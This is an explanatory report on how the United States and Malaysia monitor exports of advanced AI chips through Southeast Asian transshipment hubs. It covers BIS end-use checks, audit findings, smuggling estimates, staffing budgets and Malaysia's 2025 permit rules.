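# End-use monitoring and audits of AI chips in transshipment hubs

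## Why AI chips pass through third countries, and what end-use monitoring is meant to catch

End-use monitoring means checking, after a sale, that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the declared buyer is using them for the declared purpose. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly responsible for this. BIS is the part of the Department of Commerce that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have restricted sales to China of AI chips, meaning processors, and servers containing them, powerful enough to fall under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the US control list. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the purpose is to limit China's military modernization and surveillance.

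As sales to China shrank, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, ranking much higher than the size of their economies would suggest (National Law Review, 2026). Some of this growth is ordinary business. Companies such as Oracle are investing heavily in Malaysian data centers, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. But the law also made these countries convenient, because until November 2026 a seller could in practice ship AI chips to most companies there without a BIS license, so no official in Washington had to approve the buyer first. Several of them are also transshipment hubs, countries through which many goods pass on their way elsewhere, often through free trade zones with light inspection.

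### The path of one server

Nvidia, in California, designs the H100 chip, and a contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes it. A server maker such as Super Micro or Dell builds eight of the chips into a server and might sell it through a distributor to a data center operator in Malaysia. The operator installs the server and rents it to a tenant, a company that uses space or computing power in another company's data center. The tenant may have customers of its own.

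Ownership changes at each sale. Location can change while the chips are with a carrier or in a warehouse, and again after installation if someone removes the server. Use can change without the hardware moving, as when the operator signs a new tenant. In the US prosecutions that Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reviews, the alleged deception mostly happened in transit. Defendants allegedly named freight forwarders as the final recipients, or put an invented brand on the hardware and declared it as "adapters".

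US law applies to the server along this whole route, even if the server never enters the United States. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that, under the foreign direct product rules, the United States claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with US technology. The controls can then apply to a chip's use, storage and disposal as well as its sale.

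The EAR distinguish between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a server can be transferred without being moved. The end user is the party that finally receives and uses the item, and the end use is what that party does with it. Transshipment, the passage of goods through one country on the way to another, is lawful in itself. Diversion is delivery to a place, user or use other than the one the parties declared or BIS licensed.

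BIS measures a chip's power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is why the formula includes a 2. At its peak, an H100 performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832, the value that National Law Review gives. A chip that ran half as fast on 16-bit numbers would have the same TPP. The TPP of multiple chips is added together, so the eight-chip server has a TPP of 126,656.

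Researchers who estimate smuggling use a related unit, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines it as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000 and counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

### The rules, 2022 to 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS issued the first controls on AI chips, directed at China.
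- October 17, 2023: BIS extended the license requirement to more than 40 countries. It had seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert or access restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The same rule brought in a test of headquarters: a buyer anywhere in the world needs a license if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on November 17, 2023. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among the 40.
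- January 15, 2025: In its last days the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that, as Miller & Chevalier (2026) describe it, sorted countries into three tiers.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and meanwhile would not enforce it. BIS also gave sellers a list of warning signs of diversion.
- November 19, 2026: BIS published BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts the renting of large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

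Since January 2026 BIS has also considered licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable earlier-generation chips to customers in China case by case.

### Three failures that need different checks

A server sold to a Malaysian data center can end up serving a Chinese company in three ways, and an inspector who looks for only one can easily miss the other two.

The hardware may move on to China. Sending covered chips there without a license has been illegal since October 2022, and the list of covered chips has grown since then. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits, came under a license requirement in April 2025. Physical inspection is well suited to catching diversion to China. An inspector visits the declared address and counts the hardware against a list of serial numbers, but a server that is there on the day of the visit can be moved the next week.

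The declared buyer may be a front for someone else. In one case described by Morrison Foerster, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, bought AI chips and used fake contracts to present them as destined for Malaysia and Thailand. A front that sends chips on to China breaks the 2022 rule. A genuine business with a Chinese parent is harder to detect, because its servers may be at the declared location. Selling chips to such a company in Singapore or Malaysia has required a license since November 17, 2023, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms.

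BIS had to confirm it because its own rule changes had made it unclear. In January 2025 it moved the requirement for some of these items into the part of the regulations that held the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes industry-wide confusion about what remained in force. BIS did not clarify until May 31, 2026 that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. It added that genuine data center operators who already had such chips could keep using and servicing them until further notice. For at least a year, some sellers may have shipped to Chinese-owned companies believing they needed no license. To find those sales, an investigator needs company registers, shareholder records and the names on the bank transfers, because counting servers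 would not reveal them.

In other cases, the hardware stays where it is and the buyer is who it claims to be, but a Chinese company rents access to the chips. The company usually connects remotely, though its staff can also travel to the data center. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centers there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the matter. If the report is accurate, no chips crossed a border, and an inspector checking serial numbers would have found every server in place.

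Whether such use was illegal before November 2026 is disputed. The industry generally treated it as lawful if the customer was not on a US blacklist and the work did not serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered data centers whose main user was a Chinese company. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive prohibition, since the 2023 text did not expressly cover computing power delivered as a service. A bill that the House of Representatives passed 369 to 22 in January 2026 gives this view some support, because it would expressly extend export control law to remote access. The bill's backers called it a clarification, but they also spoke of a loophole. The law is clearer from November 19, 2026, when a seller needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of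 computing power.

An auditor has to examine tenants' contracts, bills and access logs to detect this kind of use. In some ways this is easier than tracking physical shipments. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that cloud companies already meter usage for billing and can cut a customer off. It also describes the obvious way to evade detection, which is to split one large job across many small rentals, each below the threshold. Catching that would mean comparing the accounts of many lawful customers, which would intrude somewhat on their privacy.

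The three routes are also substitutes. While Chinese companies could rent chips, they had less reason to pay smugglers. Tang and Tran warn that tighter limits on cloud access could push demand back toward hardware and add to the pressure on gray markets, so the November 2026 rule may increase the workload of inspectors who count servers.

Sellers are responsible for much of the checking, because several of these rules depend on what the seller knew. The EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller who notices a warning sign and ships anyway can be liable. The warning signs that BIS listed in May 2025, which Morgan Lewis quotes, cover all three failures. They include an unknown installation address, a customer who will not disclose its parent company, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese companies.

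### How many chips have gone astray

At least one defendant in a US smuggling case has pleaded guilty to diverting AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such diversion, which is no longer tenable. It is still unclear how many chips are diverted.

The most thorough estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's.

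Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. For the first, on the export side, it added up the publicly alleged cases of 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and investigators see about a quarter of the traffic. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, on the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), made an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, and got about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates by simulation, with more weight on the export side.

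The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI had no measured detection rate for chip smuggling, so it drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent) and allowed a range of 10 to 80 percent. For the same known cases, a 10 percent detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent rate.

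The Super Micro prosecution and the Megaspeed affair also account for almost nine tenths of the total in the list of known cases. When Epoch AI published, courts had ruled on few of the allegations, and Epoch AI's estimate for Megaspeed ranged from zero to 50,000 diverted chips.

Other estimates are similar. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the figure for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. As part of its evidence, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data "likely unreliable". An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it seems, because the ChinaTalk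 figure builds on the CNAS one and Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and their sales largely from CNAS.

Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips at the average price in the Super Micro case, roughly $31,000 a chip. This conversion is crude, and two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when one customs service records where goods were made and the other records where they went next.

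Far fewer shipments can be traced individually. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. It says this is almost certainly an undercount, because it included only chips that those records explicitly mention.

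All these figures cover only hardware that entered China. Epoch AI excluded chips that Chinese customers used abroad, a practice it described in April 2026 as generally permitted. Even an exact count of smuggled chips would therefore omit the computing power that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia or Singapore.

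## How US officials check exported goods abroad, and how many checks they can make

BIS monitors exported goods mainly through in-person visits, which it calls end-use checks. In a pre-license check, an official visits a proposed buyer before BIS decides on a license application, to find out whether the company is genuine and reliable. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to see whether the goods arrived and whether the declared user is using them as declared.

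Export control officers, who are BIS officials at US embassies and consulates, make most of these visits, and each covers a region. *Export Controls*, a February 2025 report on firearms by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes what BIS does where there is no officer. It can send a Sentinel team of special agents from the United States for about two weeks, generally between May and September, or ask diplomats to make the visit. According to GAO, the agents seldom know the country, and a diplomat whose main job is trade promotion may have to inspect a distributor that the same office introduced to a US seller.

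### From the shipping record to the visit

An export compliance specialist starts a check by searching shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations. BIS gives the specialists a targeting strategy each year, and a supervisor approves the targets they choose. The fullest public account of these steps is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which reviewed checks related to Russia and Belarus.

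The specialist then tries to get the paperwork from the exporter:

- the license and its conditions, if there is a license
- the export declaration
- the airway bill or bill of lading, and the purchase order or invoice
- a product description, technical specifications or pictures

Next the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date through the embassy. BIS special agents can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States, but they cannot conduct investigations during a verification visit abroad, as GAO explained in its first major review of these checks, *Export Controls* (2004). The officer therefore needs the company's cooperation, and often its government's, to get in.

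Governments differ in how much checking they allow. When GAO asked in 2003, China required BIS to follow a set protocol and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year. Hong Kong let US officials check whatever they liked without telling the authorities. India had refused access to some sites until May 2003. These terms are more than twenty years old and may have changed, but they show that the number of checks BIS can make depends on host governments as well as on how many officers it hires. Where officials must give advance notice, a dishonest company has time to prepare.

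At the site, the officer's most important task is to inspect the goods, or the records of where they went. The guidelines that GAO reviewed in 2004 told officials to establish five things:

- whether the goods are at the facility
- whether the company can account for the whole shipment
- whether it is using the equipment as the license states
- whether there are signs of impropriety
- whether its answers are evasive

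Officials did not always visit the company using the goods or see the goods themselves. GAO read the reports of 428 post-shipment verifications from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 in countries it considered a concern, such as China, India and Russia. In 104 of them, officials had visited the importer instead of the company using the goods, yet they rated 57 of those visits favorable. In 62 cases, they gave a favorable rating although no one had seen the item. One Indian importer had sold its thermal cameras to other companies, and officials had to rely on its account of how those companies were using them.

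GAO noted in 2025 that a check on a freight forwarder may confirm that it passed the goods on properly without establishing where they ended up. This weakness matters for AI chips because they are often sold through distributors and freight forwarders. A distributor in Singapore could honestly pass such a check while its customer was sending servers containing the chips to China.

Officers also need to understand the technology they are checking. Of the 26 special agents who answered GAO's survey for the 2004 report, more than three quarters had received no training in the fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks, including electronics, telecommunications and information security. In February 2003, however, Commerce gave a team of government engineers a day's instruction on semiconductor manufacturing tools before they went to inspect some in China. More than twenty years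 later, GAO found that BIS still had no training designed for new export control officers. Their handbook dated from 2016, and none of the four officers GAO interviewed had overlapped with the person they replaced. BIS responded that it mostly hires people who already have investigative experience.

### Ratings, and what happens after a bad or refused check

The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor at BIS makes the final decision. BIS recorded 676 checks as mainly about Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the table shows how many received each rating.

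| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The user is complying with the license and the regulations | Nothing further | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of misuse, diversion or another violation | Add the parties to the Watch List and open an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or the officer could not find it | Add the parties to the Watch List and consider nominating them to the Unverified List | 94 |

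A company that turns an officer away thus gets an unverified rating, which is not a finding that it broke the law.

BIS uses its internal Watch List to flag license applicants for closer screening and to pick candidates for further checks. The public Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy and reliability US officials could not confirm through an end-use check. Commerce created it in 2002 and told exporters to treat a listed party as a warning sign. It stopped updating the list in 2008, after widening the criteria for the Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot receive controlled goods without a license. By 2012 the Unverified List had become less important and had 36 names, and Commerce was considering abolishing it, according to a GAO report from that year, *Export Controls*. BIS has since brought it back into use and revised it in April 2025.

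In a transshipment hub, putting a buyer on the public Unverified List may be more useful than putting it on the Watch List, which suppliers cannot see. If the buyer needs no license, BIS receives no application to screen against the Watch List, but suppliers can still check the Unverified List before they ship.

An unfavorable rating can also lead to an investigation and a penalty. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his testimony to Congress as BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters (2026) said the maximum financial penalty was too low to deter violations. It is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The process is also slow. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases it opened on exports to Russia or Belarus during the period the inspector general reviewed. A case generally takes four to five years, and by then the chips involved would be well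 behind the newest ones.

### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, the year to September 30, 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 were pre-license checks and 1,786 (97 percent) took place after the goods had shipped. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so it visited a party before deciding in fewer than one case in 500. One obstacle is that officials have to make a pre-license check within 14 days of the request. Sentinel teams can rarely do this because they plan their trips weeks ahead.

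Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the year's checks. GAO counted 11 officer positions on October 1, 2024, the first day of that fiscal year, and BIS has described its overseas staff as 11 officers and one analyst in ten locations. The workload per person was then roughly:

0.88 × 1,840 ≈ 1,619 checks

1,619 ÷ 11 ≈ 147 checks each, or 1,619 ÷ 12 ≈ 135 if the analyst is included

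That is about three checks a week all year, each requiring its own paperwork, travel and report. The true average was lower if BIS filled new posts during the year. Officers also have other duties, such as explaining US rules to foreign companies and working with host governments.

These figures cover every kind of item under the EAR, from firearms to semiconductors. The annual report does not break down the 1,840 checks by country or product, so it does not show how many involved AI chips or how many took place in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore. The average across the 73 countries was about 25 checks per country a year, for all goods combined.

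The best public figures for the hubs are old. For a 2012 report, GAO selected 13 transshipment countries and territories, including Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia, and analyzed 1,412 checks from fiscal 2008 to 2010 that had ended in a favorable or unfavorable rating. Commerce had made 57 percent of them in the 13 places, and a third of those were unfavorable. The United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong, Singapore, Taiwan and China received 49 percent of all 1,412 checks. The other eight places, which included Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, received about 8 percent, or some 110 checks in three years. A single officer in Singapore was responsible for those three countries and the Philippines.

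BIS made 1,509 checks in 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013, according to a second GAO report titled *Export Controls* (2025), which covers BIS's workforce. The 2025 total was 22 percent higher than in 2023. Over the same years, BIS took on much more to check, including firearms that the State Department used to handle, the sanctions on Russia and the chip controls on China.

### What the inspector general found in 2026

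The Commerce Department's inspector general published two audits of end-use checks in 2026. Neither was about Southeast Asia or AI chips, but they are relevant because the same office selects, records and follows up checks everywhere, and because the trade with Russia that BIS was trying to detect also passed through third countries.

The Russia and Belarus audit, published in May, covered fiscal 2022 and 2023. The auditors reviewed 157 of the 676 checks: all 132 with a bad rating and 25 favorable ones that they picked by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who chose the targets. Most did not know or did not use BIS's targeting strategy. One searched for transactions up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. None had carried out a risk assessment. The specialists worked through millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets, because their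 database was built for tracking investigations and could not combine data sources or raise alerts.

Record-keeping was also poor. For 111 of the 157 checks (71 percent), the database lacked shipping records or the evidence that officers had collected on site. Specialists later found further documents for 79 of these, but for seven they had nothing, not even the trip report. The supervisors who decided the final ratings had often seen only a summary. The auditors deliberately looked at bad checks, so the 71 percent failure rate does not describe all of BIS's checks, but these are the ones for which an investigator would most need the evidence.

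Follow-up was uneven. Specialists had opened leads for 31 of the 38 unfavorable checks. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 had not led to a Watch List entry, and BIS made another 19 entries only after the auditors asked. One entry came 706 days after the check closed. Only eight of the 94 led to an Unverified List entry, and specialists admitted they should have nominated the parties in 19 more. In one of these cases, a company that had supposedly received goods in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer the officer's request. The officer recommended listing the company, but BIS did not list it.

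The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) followed in June and covered post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS had approved 642 verifications, about one for every 14,600 of the 9.3 million exports. The auditors examined the records of all 642 and found 99 still open months or years later. In 23 of those cases, no one had made the visit. The shipments in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million in total, and the public version of the audit leaves out what they were. The other 76 had passed BIS's deadlines, which give specialists ten days to submit a favorable result and five days to submit an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists had failed to open five investigative leads and had left the parties in 13 checks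 off the Watch List.

BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The database could not send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to find overdue checks. BIS told the auditors that it would not add reminders, because it planned to replace all its information technology.

BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit: to track each check until it closes and to report regularly to the head of enforcement. It objected to the inspector general's conclusion that it had not taken adequate action on China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It accepted four of six recommendations on Russia and Belarus. It rejected a recommendation to study the cost of automated tools, saying it was already working on such tools as funding allowed, and the inspector general treated that point as settled.

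The inspector general and BIS still disagreed about how many checks are enough. The inspector general stressed that officers check less than 1 percent of exported items and asked BIS to work out a suitable number of high-risk shipments to check. BIS replied that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or carry little risk, which is a fair objection to the percentage. It also argued that a fixed target would push officers to rush. The inspector general was not persuaded, because BIS already sets annual targets for end-use checks.

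BIS defended itself by noting that almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks (132 of 676) had unfavorable results, which it took as proof that the checks work. The count is correct, but in 94 of those 132 cases the officer could not complete the check. The other 38, about 6 percent of all 676 checks, found signs of an actual violation. Neither percentage measures how common diversion is, because specialists choose suspicious-looking shipments to check.

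Some of these problems date back to at least 2020, when the inspector general reported that targeting was inconsistent and that some checks had been left open for years. BIS then promised standard procedures, but the guides it wrote covered only how to enter data.

### Staff and money

BIS has 25 enforcement officials overseas, up from 11 or 12 in earlier counts, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the July 2026 testimony of BIS head Jeffrey Kessler. He described enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and asked Congress to pay for 65 officials overseas. The enforcement unit's budget was $87 million in fiscal 2025 and $122 million in fiscal 2026. The request would raise it to $301 million in fiscal 2027 and increase the unit's positions from 299 to 669.

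If each of 65 officers made as many visits as their predecessors did in 2025, BIS could make about 9,000 checks a year, five times the current number. The backlog found by the inspector general would grow unless the specialists who select shipments and close files kept up. BIS asked for 57 more analysts in the office that does this work, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

Congress raised BIS's funding from $191 million to $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary, which was less than the 59 percent increase BIS had requested. House appropriators had proposed the full request, $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), and Senate appropriators had proposed $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The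 inspector general mentions that Congress also recently provided money specifically for hiring export control officers.

BIS requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a spending bill that includes an increase for BIS (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft, dated November 12, would provide $414.2 million, 92 percent of the request. By then the fiscal year was six weeks old, and the committee had not yet amended or voted on the draft. The draft does not specify a number of overseas posts, so even if it passes, BIS will decide how much of the money goes to visits.

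Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters made a similar case, citing $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures from enforcement in fiscal 2025. But one settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, made up $95 million of that year's roughly $108 million in civil penalties. Large cases against US companies are weak evidence of what another officer in Southeast Asia would find, so the stronger argument for the posts is that 11 or 12 people could not cover the world.

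It is harder to say whether 65 is the right number. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. When GAO asked for the analysis behind a more recent staffing estimate, BIS did not provide the model it had used. Hiring may also be slow, since 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

### Buyers who needed no license

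BIS may check any exported item that is subject to the EAR, with or without a license. Before November 2026, most chip sales to Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore did not require a license. Officers could still visit data centers there, but the lack of a license requirement limited what they could learn from a visit.

A license applicant tells BIS in advance who will use the goods and for what, and the license usually carries conditions. Of the licenses Commerce approved for countries of concern in fiscal 2000 to 2002, 99 percent had them. Commerce had 54 standard conditions on matters such as who could have access to an item. One ruled out military users, and another barred connecting the equipment to a wide-area network without US permission. An officer can go through a license's conditions at the site. In a Malaysian data center that had bought its servers without a license, the officer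 could ask whether any had gone to China and whether the owner had a Chinese parent. But the officer had no license terms on tenants to compare with the customer list, and so could rate the site favorably even if a Chinese company was renting all of its chips.

The missing license also made it harder to choose whom to visit. BIS cannot do a pre-license check without an application, so it would usually learn of a sale only after shipment. One of the specialists' main tools is the Automated Export System, in which exporters declare goods leaving the United States. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia does not leave the United States, so it would not normally appear in the system, even though US law applies to it. BIS would have to learn of it from the manufacturer, foreign customs data or an informant.

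Visits to unlicensed buyers can still catch many violations that an officer can see, such as missing goods or a false address. GAO counted 238 unfavorable post-shipment checks in the 13 transshipment countries from 2008 to 2010, and 223 of them (94 percent) involved goods exported without a license. That share is high partly because officials mostly checked such goods there, but roughly a third of those 640 or so checks were unfavorable. Commerce officials also told GAO that integrated circuits were reaching China through Hong Kong, which needed no license for them at the time.

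Under the rule of November 2026, BIS can attach conditions to most sales of AI chips to the Southeast Asian hubs and visit buyers before it decides on a license. Conditions help only if the user knows about them and someone checks that they are followed. GAO visited or interviewed 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia for its 2004 report. Only five had a copy of the license conditions, and nine said US officials had not discussed the conditions with them. In 2025, Defense Department officials told GAO about seven final licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the reviewing agencies had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply to the sale.

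## Malaysia: export permits, airport seizures and unregistered data center tenants

US export control officers need a company's cooperation to enter a data center in Malaysia, but Malaysian officials enforcing their own export law can search premises, read computer records and seize cargo without it. How well anyone can monitor AI chips in the country therefore depends largely on what Malaysian law covers and who is available to enforce it.

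### How Malaysia became a data center location and a transit point

Malaysia's data centers cluster in Johor, the state next to Singapore. InfoCom's *Οι τεχνολογικοί κολοσσοί θα πληρώνουν περισσότερο για ενέργεια στη Μαλαισία* (2025) lists cheap land and labor, nearness to Singapore, and Singapore's moratorium on new data centers from 2019 to 2022 as attractions. Data centers made up 0.4 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021. In the first half of 2026 they made up 43.9 percent, worth RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reported that by late November the government had approved 117 data centers, of which at least 55 were operating.

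The Straits Times relayed an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The figure is rough because it measures electrical capacity, which includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI chips, and because the government has no customer records to check it against. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer, but the national share could be close to half even if every partner complied. But Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that the largest cloud companies in the country are mostly Western and mainly use the capacity themselves. Both accounts could be true if Chinese customers rent mostly from smaller operators.

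The logistics networks that serve Malaysia's legitimate trade also suit smugglers. Taiwan, where contract manufacturers build many AI servers, exported $3.4 million of computers to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some of the 2025 increase may have come from buyers rushing to order before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. The trade category also includes laptops, so the figures don't measure how many AI servers arrived. They also don't measure how many of those servers stayed in Malaysia.

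In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, told the *Financial Times* that Washington wanted servers to reach their intended data centers and not "suddenly move to another ship", as *Fortune* reported. He and the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, set up a data center task force. Malaysian police, customs and the communications regulator were already investigating servers that had arrived from Singapore and might have contained Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore*.

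The Standard's *Malaysia foils $12 mn AI chip smuggling bid* reported that the authorities had previously said they had found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips. They reached the same conclusion about reports that a Chinese company was developing AI on Nvidia servers in Malaysia, but renting servers there would not have involved any trade in chips.

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from California to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. By November 2026, BIS was requiring licenses for most sales to Malaysia, which it placed among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", The Vanguard USA (2026) reported.

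### What the July 2025 permit covers

Malaysia responded to US pressure on July 14, 2025, by requiring permits for AI chips leaving or passing through the country. Gerald Mako, in Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, judges that it acted faster than Thailand or Singapore. The legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which Malaysia passed to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. The Act lists strategic items that always need a permit, and section 12 extends control to unlisted items that someone might use for such weapons. These chips were not on the list, so the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) relied on section 12.

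The thresholds in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) follow the US ones. The directive covers a chip if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92

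Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimeters. This measure covers small chips that are fast for their size, which a buyer could combine in large numbers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the first threshold. Servers containing covered chips are also covered. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers do not design or market them for data centers.

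The permit applies to exports, transshipment and transit, including through free trade zones. Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the exporter emails an assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, the MITI office that administers the Act, at least 30 days before the shipment. The form covers the chip model and quantity, the end user and its address, the end use, the route and the carrier. The Secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. An applicant for a permit must also supply the manufacturer's export classification and a reexport license from the country where the chips originated.

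That last requirement is the strongest part of the procedure, because a smuggler sending chips to China would have no US license to show. The form itself is weaker. It has no field for serial numbers, so an official could not later match a server found in China to a Malaysian application. It also has no field for the end user's parent company, so a Chinese-owned buyer in a third country could appear to be a local business.

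It is less clear who has to notify the Secretariat. MITI announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that all such movements of US-origin chips needed a permit. Under the directive, however, someone must give notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity", which the Act defines as work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in it. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such suspicion need not notify anyone. The firm also notes that the directive covers chips from any country, not only the United States.

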